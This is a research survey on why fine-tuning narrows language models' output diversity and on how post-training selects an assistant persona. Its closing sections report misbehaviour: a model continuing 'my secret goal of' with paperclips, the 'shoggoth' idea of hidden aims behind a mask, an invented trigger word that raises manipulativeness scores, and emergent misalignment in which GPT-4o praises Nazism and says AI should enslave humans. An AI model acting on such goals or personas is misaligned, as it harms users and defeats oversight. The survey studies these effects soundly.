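Assistants from different companies can also resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. Each model answered every request 50 times at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9. In 79% of cases, the answers from a single model had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

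For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same prompt naturally share a topic and format. They reanalysed part of the original data, looking for pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

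In the original study, 61% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

The average can also hide how answers repeat. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two main groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label 2,150 of that study's answers by what they compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%, along with many rarer comparisons. Of the answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% mentioned a river. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

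People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models could be reproducing a human habit. Neither study has human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource some, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received. The studies also don't separate fine-tuning from other possible causes, such as shared training data.

A different prompt can restore some of the missing variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. Among the answers that their labelling model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

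### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Models often reuse the same names and settings in their stories, and researchers can trace this habit into the training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four recent models, using simple prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including Elias, Mara, Elara and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" alone appeared in 51.2%. The repetition varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tended to use Elias and GPT-5.4-Mini tended to use Mara, while Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

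The fourth model was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, whose training data is public. The table shows how many times each word appears per million words.

| Text | Elias | Elara | lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in the pretraining data | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in the post-training data | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |
| Stories written by the Olmo model | 893 | 6,626 | 1,959 |

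The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in the pretraining fiction, but the model uses "Elara" about 60 times as often as the post-training stories do, and "lighthouse" almost 200 times as often. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. A model that used these words as often as its post-training stories do would include them in at most about one story in ten.

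Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but haven't tested, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and leaves the lighthouse as a safe choice. The result partly fits the salient-authors hypothesis, since a small part of the training data has an outsized influence on the output. But this amplification appears to happen in post-training, and it favours gentle stories about keepers and clockmakers over more sensational material in the training data.

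Language models reuse the same character names, and banning the most common ones doesn't solve the problem. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had an average 7.3% chance of sharing a name, as if the model drew every name from a list of about 14 equally common ones. When the researchers banned the most frequent names, the models overused others instead, and the share of names found in civil registries fell by more than half.

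In another method, which worked better, the model wrote each story with placeholders for the names and then proposed several sets of names. A program chose among them, favoring names the model had used less. This reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.4%, and the names were nearly as realistic as before. The models can therefore still produce a wide range of names, though they rarely do so by default.

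### Removing errors and removing variety

A loss of variety can be an improvement. If a base model gives ten different answers to a sum, at least nine of them are wrong, and training should get rid of those. Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to test how much of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers. They measured variety among all the answers and separately among the correct ones. If training had removed only errors, the variety among correct answers would have stayed the same.

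| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following formatting instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57% to 64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

On HumanEval, the lost variety consisted almost entirely of errors. On the mathematics tests, more than half of the loss affected correct solutions, which can differ in method and explanation even when the result is the same. The drop in variety among correct answers was small in absolute terms, from an effective number of 1.7 for the base model to between 1.3 and 1.6 for the finished models on most tasks. But the finished models had more correct answers per batch, about 15 of 16 on GSM8K against 8.5 for the base model. A larger set of correct answers has more room for variety, so the comparison probably understates the narrowing.

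Losing this variety also makes majority voting less useful. On GSM8K, voting improved the base model's accuracy by 24% and the Think model's by only 0.4%, though the Think model was already far more accurate on a single try. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception the question was testing.

The effective number of stories per prompt fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in the finished models of both lines. Stories have no correct answer, so the researchers used a judge model to compare their quality. It chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons. Many of the lost stories were therefore probably bad, and people's low ranking of the base model's poems supports this.

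The win rates may still exaggerate the improvement. The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, and the Instruct line was trained partly on GPT-4.1's answers. Schaeffer and colleagues cite evidence that such judges prefer text resembling their own. The judge also compared stories in pairs, one from each model, so a story about a lighthouse keeper could win even though the model had written thousands of others like it.

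## Why fine-tuning narrows the output

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but narrows the model's output because its data is different. On the web, many writers continue a vague opening in different ways, whereas an SFT dataset usually pairs each prompt with one answer. Preference training narrows the output in another way, by aiming to make highly rated answers more likely regardless of how often people would give them.

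### One target answer per prompt

Suppose that 40% of people asked for a metaphor about time would choose a river, 30% a thief and 30% something else. A model trained on all their answers minimizes its loss by matching these shares. If a fine-tuning dataset contains the prompt only once, with a river as the answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that, in theory, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) therefore moves all the probability to the target answer.

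Real models learn what the answers to similar prompts have in common, even though they don't memorise every example. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with synthetic short stories labelled by topic. The researchers built training sets of about 200,000 stories each, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. After SFT, models trained on more topics wrote stories on a wider variety of topics. Since the sets were the same size, this is good evidence that SFT on a narrower range of examples makes a model's output narrower.

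Springer and colleagues found that models trained on more SFT data wrote less varied stories, as did models that fitted the data more closely. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after tuning the larger models generally wrote less varied ones. This may be because a larger model can fit a narrow dataset more closely. *PRISM* (2026) makes a related argument about reasoning. It says that training on one worked solution per problem leaves out many valid methods, but that adding solutions doesn't help if training still concentrates on one of them.

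If the narrow content of the examples causes the narrowing, a model should keep its variety when it learns how to answer without also learning what to write about. Springer and colleagues tried to separate these two kinds of learning. They pretrained small models on text with short tags that described the topic, people and places in each passage. Each SFT example contained a prompt, some tags and an answer, but the loss left out nearly all the tags, so SFT did little to teach the models its narrow range of subjects. Given a prompt, these models generate tags and then an answer that fits them. One story began with tags for Baghdad and a man called Mir Hussein, while an ordinary SFT model wrote about a girl called Alice in a tiny cottage.

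The table shows the average entropy of eight story features, such as genre, location and the main character's name. Higher values mean more variety.

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| SFT with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

For the largest model, the tags closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary SFT and the base model. That is the headline figure, but the same calculation gives 73% and 56% for the two smaller models. When the models answered without generating tags, their variety fell to between 6.26 and 7.01, close to ordinary SFT.

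The method kept average accuracy on nine standard tests within 1.4 points of ordinary SFT. But another language model has to tag the pretraining text, and the tags take up part of the training budget. Adding tags only at the SFT stage helped much less, raising the 1-billion-parameter model from 6.64 to 7.06, so developers can't easily apply the method to an existing base model. Springer and colleagues also stopped after SFT, so preference training might remove the variety.

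### How reward training amplifies small preferences

Preference training usually tries to earn a high reward while staying close to the starting model. For a single prompt, the objective is to maximise:

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward, and π_base is the starting model, which has often already been through SFT. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the pretraining loss. A larger β weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Some papers multiply the penalty by β instead, so a larger β strengthens it.

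The best possible solution is:

π*(y) = π_base(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution π* is optimal because the objective equals (ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*)) / β, and the divergence is smallest only when π matches π*.

Suppose 60% of a starting model's answers favour keeping the clock change and 40% oppose it. If answers in favour earn 0.5 more reward, training multiplies their odds by exp(0.5β). The table shows the share of answers in favour after perfect training.

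| Reward advantage of answers in favour | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 95% | 99.6% |
| −0.5 | 48% | 11% | 1% |

A reward gap of 0.5 represents only a mild preference. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), so this gap means 62% of raters prefer one answer and 38% the other. At β = 10, the fine-tuned model gives the majority's answer 99.6% of the time. If the starting model were evenly split, training would reproduce the raters' split only at β = 1.

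GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself therefore causes collapse, so even an algorithm that optimises it perfectly will collapse. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. The paper gives 0.001 as an example of a low penalty coefficient, which corresponds to β = 1,000 here. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

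Their other argument concerns answers with equal rewards, which are common when a program marks solutions only as right or wrong. The formula then keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. A correct but unusual solution stays rare relative to the usual one, even though both earn the same reward.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, since every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. That is correct, but an answer with a tiny probability will rarely appear. With the minority view at 0.4%, someone who asked the question ten times would have about a 4% chance of seeing it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse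 to the reward term and says the penalty only opposes it. All three accounts fit the formula, and they differ mainly in what they count as collapse.

If the objective causes the narrowing, a different objective should reduce it. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives. They report more variety with no loss of quality, in language models and in a model that designs molecules. In the example with equal rewards, a 60/40 split and β = 10, adding ln(1.5)/10, or about 0.04, to the rarer answer's reward would make the two equally likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by its current probability. Without a KL penalty, the probabilities then become proportional to the rewards, so two answers with rewards of 3 and 2 would get probabilities of 60% and 40%.

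Another option is to reward variety directly. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a model writes six answers to each prompt, each with a different instruction, such as "You are role 3". The reward combines an answer's quality with its distance in meaning from the most similar of the other five. The distance counts only if the answer passes a quality threshold based on the starting model's answers to the same prompt.

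The tuned model Qwen3-8B originally gave 18 different answers when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue. After this training, and with the role instructions, it gave 40. Its score for variety of meaning rose from 0.13 to 0.48 on open-ended requests it had not been trained on. Its average accuracy on seven standard tests, taken without the role instructions, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but two of the tests accounted for more than four fifths of the gain.

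The results were worse in other tests. When the model had to propose future scientific papers, variety hardly changed and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96. With reasoning switched on, variety on a creative benchmark tripled, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

The most useful test of the cause is training with part of the reward left out. When only quality was rewarded, the answers were less varied than the original model's answers when it was given the role instructions. Rewarding only difference produced the most variety, but accuracy collapsed when the role instructions were used. The reward therefore affects how varied the answers are, and a reward for difference needs a separate check on quality.

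### Why equally good answers can still collapse

Under the formula, equally rewarded answers should keep their original proportions, but tuned models favour one joke or metaphor over others that seem just as good. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters have a typicality bias, meaning they tend to prefer familiar, predictable text whatever its quality. The researchers relate this bias to psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to process.

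Their model of the reward is:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_base(y) + noise

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The base model's probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives:

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + αβ) exp(β r_true(y))

Among equally useful answers, the last factor is the same for all, so only the power matters. The power has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose a base model tells one coffee joke 10% of the time and 90 other, equally funny jokes 1% of the time each. If αβ is 1, the power is 2 and the common joke's share rises to 53%. If αβ is 4, its share is 99.9%. When many answers are equally good, a slight bias can therefore move nearly all the probability to the base model's most likely answer.

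To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

This shows that raters prefer more typical text, but the preference isn't necessarily a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation or detail, and the clearer one may also be more probable under a base model. So some of α could reflect real differences in helpfulness that the correctness rating doesn't capture.

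The estimate is also hard to use in the formula because the researchers fitted α to log-probabilities per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If each coffee joke is 20 tokens long and the bias applies to the average per token, the power is 1 + αβ/20. With α = 0.57, the common joke's share rises from 10% to only 18% at β = 10, but reaches 99% at β = 100. Typicality bias could still cause severe collapse, but only under much stronger reward pressure than putting α directly into the formula suggests.

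Some known habits of tuned models fit the theory better than others. The preference for the number 7 fits, since base models already have it in a weaker form. But the name Elara is rare in the fiction in Olmo's pretraining data, so a preference for whatever was already common is unlikely to have made it a favourite. A bias among raters also doesn't directly explain the large loss of variety in Olmo 3's Think line, which occurred mostly during supervised fine-tuning.

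### Asking for several answers at once

The same researchers suggest a remedy that needs no further training. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. They reason that the most typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes should contain a range of them, whereas a request for one joke most typically produces a particular joke.

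The researchers tested this on models from several companies, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The table shows variety of meaning as a percentage.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Several answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Several answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for several answers, even without probabilities, produced about two thirds of the total improvement for poems, three fifths for stories and nine tenths for jokes. People also compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). They gave an average of 1.83 to jokes requested singly, 2.93 to those from a plain list and 3.01 to those from a list with probabilities. In their ratings of poems and stories, adding probabilities made more difference than asking for a list.

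*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% of the valid ones if simply asked for all of them, and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Adding the request for probabilities to the plain prompt lowered GPT-4o's coverage to 87.2%, but slightly raised that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, from 92.4% to 93.8%.

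*Verbalized Sampling* reports recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity, so fine-tuning can't have erased all of it. Springer and colleagues likewise found that asking for many stories in one context increased variety but didn't restore it to the base model's level. Asking for several answers can also lower their quality, particularly in smaller models.

The remedy is only weak evidence for typicality bias, though. Repeating an item in a list would be a mistake, so asking the model for a list should increase variety no matter what narrowed its default output.

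### Whose opinions reward models favour

A reward model can also favour some people's opinions over others. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from the same kind of Pew polls that researchers had used to study language models' opinions. Elle had each model score every answer option, then converted the scores into a distribution:

share of option y = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(option))

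The reward models tended to favour the same groups. When Elle ranked 60 demographic groups by how well each model matched their opinions, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked poorly. Describing a target group in the prompt did not steer the rewards towards that group's opinions.

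These results don't explain why OpenAI's early tuned models sounded more like liberal, wealthy and well-educated Americans. The seven reward models did not include OpenAI's own, and other parts of post-training could also have shaped the models' opinions. Flat distributions may also explain some of the match with lower-income people, as they may have for the early base models.

Elle's formula gives the result of reward training when β = 1 and the starting model gives every option the same probability. A larger β produces a more one-sided model. For example, a reward model that splits two opinions only 62% to 38% in this test would, at β = 10, train an evenly split model to choose the favoured opinion 99.3% of the time.

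### A narrow default and a lost ability

An assistant that recommends meat dishes by default can still serve a vegan well if it changes its suggestions when asked. Dierking and colleagues use "default collapse" to mean one-sided responses to neutral prompts, and call a model "steerable" if it can take another perspective on request. They tested whether training that narrows the default responses also makes a model less steerable.

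The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six pairs of values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each pair, making twelve copies per model, and tested the copies on questions left out of the training. They applied SFT to Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, and also used RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

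The table gives Llama's results, averaged over the twelve copies. A model counted as steerable on a question only if it chose the right answer when told to follow each side. In the recognition test, the model only had to identify which answer matched a described value, again for both sides.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
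| Follows either side when instructed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

One-sided supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the models' default answers, while their ability to follow the other side declined more gradually. The effects also spread to questions about work and family, which the training had left out. In most failures, the models couldn't identify the answer that fitted the requested value. Much less often, they recognised the answer but refused to give it.

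The researchers then trained the collapsed models only to recognise which answer matched which value. This restored the models' ability to follow either side but left their default answers mostly unchanged. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from practice with the format. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can regain a lost ability without losing its narrow default.

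The DPO results also showed nearly complete default collapse at every level of pressure, but more than 80% of questions remained steerable at β = 0.5, compared with fewer than 25% at β = 20. Two models with equally one-sided defaults can therefore differ greatly in the range of answers a user can get from them.

The multiple-choice test overstates how much the models lost. When Llama wrote answers in its own words, a judge model rated how well those answers followed the instructions on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When the instructions were to take the side Llama had been trained against, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. So the model could usually still argue for that side, even though it almost never chose that side's answer when given two options.

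The RLHF experiment also tested disagreement among raters. In one condition, the researchers reversed the preferred answer on 25% of training questions. The resulting reward models still scored the majority's answer higher on nearly every question, so most of the disagreement disappeared before the language model began its own training. At the strongest pressure, β = 1,000, the language models chose the majority's side by default on 93% of questions, compared with 92% when raters were unanimous. With a 55/45 split, they did so on 70%. The reward gaps in that condition were typically 0.01 or less, but strong pressure still amplified them.

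At β = 5, even unanimous raters barely changed the default, but the same β produced a 95/5 split in the clock-change example. The effect depends on β multiplied by the reward gap, and these reward models often gave gaps well below 0.5. When the RLHF models wrote freely, their loss of steerability depended on how long they had trained, and the models trained with the weakest pressure ended up harder to steer than those trained with the strongest.

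Ordinary post-training combines many goals and seldom pushes a single value this hard, so the experiment shows what such pressure can do but doesn't measure how much ability a commercial assistant has lost. A smaller test with political survey questions found a weaker effect. Before one-sided SFT, Llama took the liberal group's position on 82% of these questions and could follow either side on only 46%. Afterward, it could follow either side on 31%.

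Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep the default from collapsing. The developer chooses how often each perspective should appear, and training adds a penalty when the model's mix of perspectives differs from that target. In the clock-change example, ordinary reward training pushes the favoured side's share towards 100% as β grows. With a 60/40 target and a penalty coefficient of 1, its share can't exceed 71%. The penalty changes only the balance between the two sides and, in theory, the model can still give the best-rated answers within each.

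In two trial runs, the researchers rewarded one value in a pair while setting a target mix for a second pair. The rewarded value rose from 43% to 97% of default choices in one run and from 82% to 91% in the other. On the second pair, the models moved closer to the target mix but didn't reach it, with the divergence falling from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67.

The practical version of the method measures the mix across all relevant questions together, because measuring it for each question would take many more samples. A model could therefore meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. A user who repeated a question would get the same opinion every time.

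## Which character fine-tuning selects, and how extreme ones return

Fine-tuning narrows the range of answers assistants give, and it also makes most of them polite, even-tempered and keen to help. Marks and colleagues argue that this character comes from pretraining. According to their persona selection model, a base model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems, and post-training selects one of them and refines its traits. If they are right, an assistant is mild because its developers chose a mild character. The wilder characters remain in the model, and a different prompt or a little more training could bring them back.

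### The persona selection model

According to the hypothesis, training on any answer should make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, even in matters unrelated to that answer. One can therefore guess what a model will learn from an answer by asking what that character would be like.

A description of the character should have a similar effect. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never trained it on German answers.

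Some other evidence comes from assistants' slips. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Researchers also wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, up to the words "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal of dangerous machines in stories about AI. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded that answer, but pretraining text contains many such stories.

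Features of a base model's internal activity also tend to keep their meaning after post-training. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, but they warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Some behavior fits no human character. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, answered that this was incorrect, then apologized and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limited ability to portray the assistant, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water would have a fictional chemist get it wrong. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to disprove, since almost any inhuman behavior could be explained as a poor portrayal.

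The main rival view holds that the network has aims of its own. Its supporters picture the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled alien creature, wearing the assistant as a mask. They think it plays the assistant only because doing so serves its aims, and that it might stop in unfamiliar circumstances. The operating-system view, at the other extreme, holds that the network only runs the simulation and that all the aims belong to the characters. A third possibility is that post-training builds a simple router that chooses between characters. For example, a model trained to hold users' attention might keep switching characters until one succeeded, even if no character had that aim.

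The evidence doesn't fit either extreme well. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the request as a line in a programming file and completed the file, as a text predictor would, with no sign of a hidden agenda. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the first lines of a recipe for anthrax, also outside a chat, it always changed the subject, which a pure predictor wouldn't do. The model's preference for "heads" in the coin-flip test is a similar exception. The assistant's traits may carry over into other text, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

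Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say they are unsure how complete their account is. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without human characters to copy, as in programs that learn chess from scratch. Longer post-training could therefore make assistants less like characters. The researchers saw no sign of this in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Where the assistant lies among other characters

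Lu and colleagues mapped the assistant's position among other characters in three tuned models. They listed 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive, and wrote five prompts for each with the help of another AI model. Each tuned model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed the answers that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the tuned model's internal activity over the rest. They also averaged its activity over its ordinary answers as an assistant.

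They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The main direction had bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. It was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

The assistant lay almost at the consultants' end of the first component, the one that most distinguishes the roles. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two outermost roles, it was 0.03 from the edge. On each of the next nine components it was at least 0.27 from either edge, so the assistant is extreme in the main way the roles differ but middling in most other ways.

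| Model | Roles close to the assistant | Roles far from it | Traits close to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Generalist, specialist, summarizer | Fool, zealot, narcissist | Calm, methodical, moderate |
| Qwen 3 32B | Interpreter, facilitator, moderator | Poet, pirate, leviathan | Pensive, meticulous, earnest |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Generalist, teacher, reviewer | Fool, zealot, procrastinator | Patient, diplomatic, supportive |

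The Assistant Axis itself is a simple difference:

axis = average activity in ordinary answers − average activity across the other roles

Lu and colleagues took the axis from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the internal activity of the base versions to find out what it represents before post-training. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". With the axis added, they wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. The base models evidently already contained a helpful human type, and post-training added associations such as being an AI.

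Steering tuned models the other way made them more likely to take on other characters. Qwen invented human lives for itself, claiming to have been born in São Paulo when prompted to act as an economist, and to be Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience, when prompted to act as a debugger. Llama produced human and nonhuman characters about equally often, and Gemma produced mostly nonhuman ones. Under the strongest steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

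The mystical character may come from the researchers' choice of roles rather than from something beneath the assistant. The axis points towards the average of the roles on their list, which included leviathans, wraiths and eldritch beings. A list of accountants, nurses and football coaches might have produced a less mystical character. Very strong steering may also push a model into states that ordinary text never produces.

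Models can also move along the axis without steering. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The model stayed in the assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. The farther an answer was from the assistant, the more often the model tended to comply with a harmful request that came next, though the correlation was moderate (r = 0.39 to 0.52). Distance alone doesn't make a character dangerous, since angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant and only the demons complied more often.

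### The assistant's usual profile

Questionnaire results suggest a similar character. In the earlier comparisons, tuned models scored higher than base models on agreeableness and lower on the dark traits. In both cases, the tuned models leaned towards answers that make a good impression. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, a 2026 study of such answers, counts high agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, and low neuroticism, as desirable.

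*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking a model to show a trait usually made that trait more visible in its dialogues. The effect was clear for openness and neuroticism but weaker for conscientiousness and agreeableness, possibly because the default character was already conscientious and agreeable, which left less room for an increase.

The profile varies between models. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou found significant differences between their six chat models on four of the five traits. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports high neuroticism in almost all the models it tested, and raised scores for depression and anxiety. Twelve of the models scored as introverts and ten as extraverts.

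High neuroticism is the hardest result to reconcile with the picture of a calm assistant, but the test that showed it most clearly also varied a good deal between runs, while two other personality questionnaires gave very stable scores. A model that tends to agree with statements would also look neurotic on any test where "yes" is usually the anxious answer. The earlier comparisons found that fine-tuned models were less neurotic than their base versions, but a model can be less neurotic than its base version and still score high by human standards.

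A model with a desirable default character can also have a very different one that testing the default alone would miss. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a model that had learned an invented word in training. By default, the model scored low on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. When the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) included the word, all three scores rose almost to the top of the scale, while agreeableness and conscientiousness fell.

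### Who appears when a model stops being an AI

If the assistant character only hid many ranting ones, removing it should bring them out. An informal experiment in 2026 tried something close to this with two small fine-tuned models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It used reinforcement learning on about 200 questions to reward the models mainly for not calling themselves an AI, and to a lesser extent for engaging and coherent answers. The reward did not specify which character they should adopt instead.

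Mistral's answers described nearly the same person in every run, a Catholic woman called Maria who was usually an immigrant to the United States or the child of immigrants. At higher temperatures, her name changed, and sometimes her country of origin did too. Llama's answers described a different person each time, but always an outdoorsy, working-class American. Its answers about an ordinary day were consistently written as a park ranger called Emily. When the prompt asked what they were if not human, Mistral's answer was a house cat and Llama's answers were various wild animals.

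The models also answered 40 political and social questions, five of which were factual controls. Without the assistant's caution, they answered more directly than before and moved towards progressive positions on most topics, but they did not become hostile.

This is weak evidence about what pretraining left behind. Both models had already been post-trained, which could have ruled out nastier replacements. The reward for engaging answers probably encouraged life stories, since earlier attempts without it had produced only flat denials. Reinforcement learning can also turn a slight preference into near certainty, so Maria could keep returning without having been the most likely character in Mistral beforehand. Still, the experiment left the replacement character open, and neither model produced a villain.

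### From insecure code to praise for dictators

Other kinds of training do produce villainous characters. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025 and call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. In reply to harmless questions unrelated to code, it also began to praise Nazi ideology, give violent advice and claim that AI should enslave humans.

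They measured misalignment with eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They sampled answers at temperature 1 and used GPT-4o to score each one for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate for GPT-4o fell to 6% on a wider set of 48 questions.

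Betley and colleagues also trained three comparison models. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. None became broadly misaligned in the same way. The researchers concluded that the apparent intention behind the code matters too.

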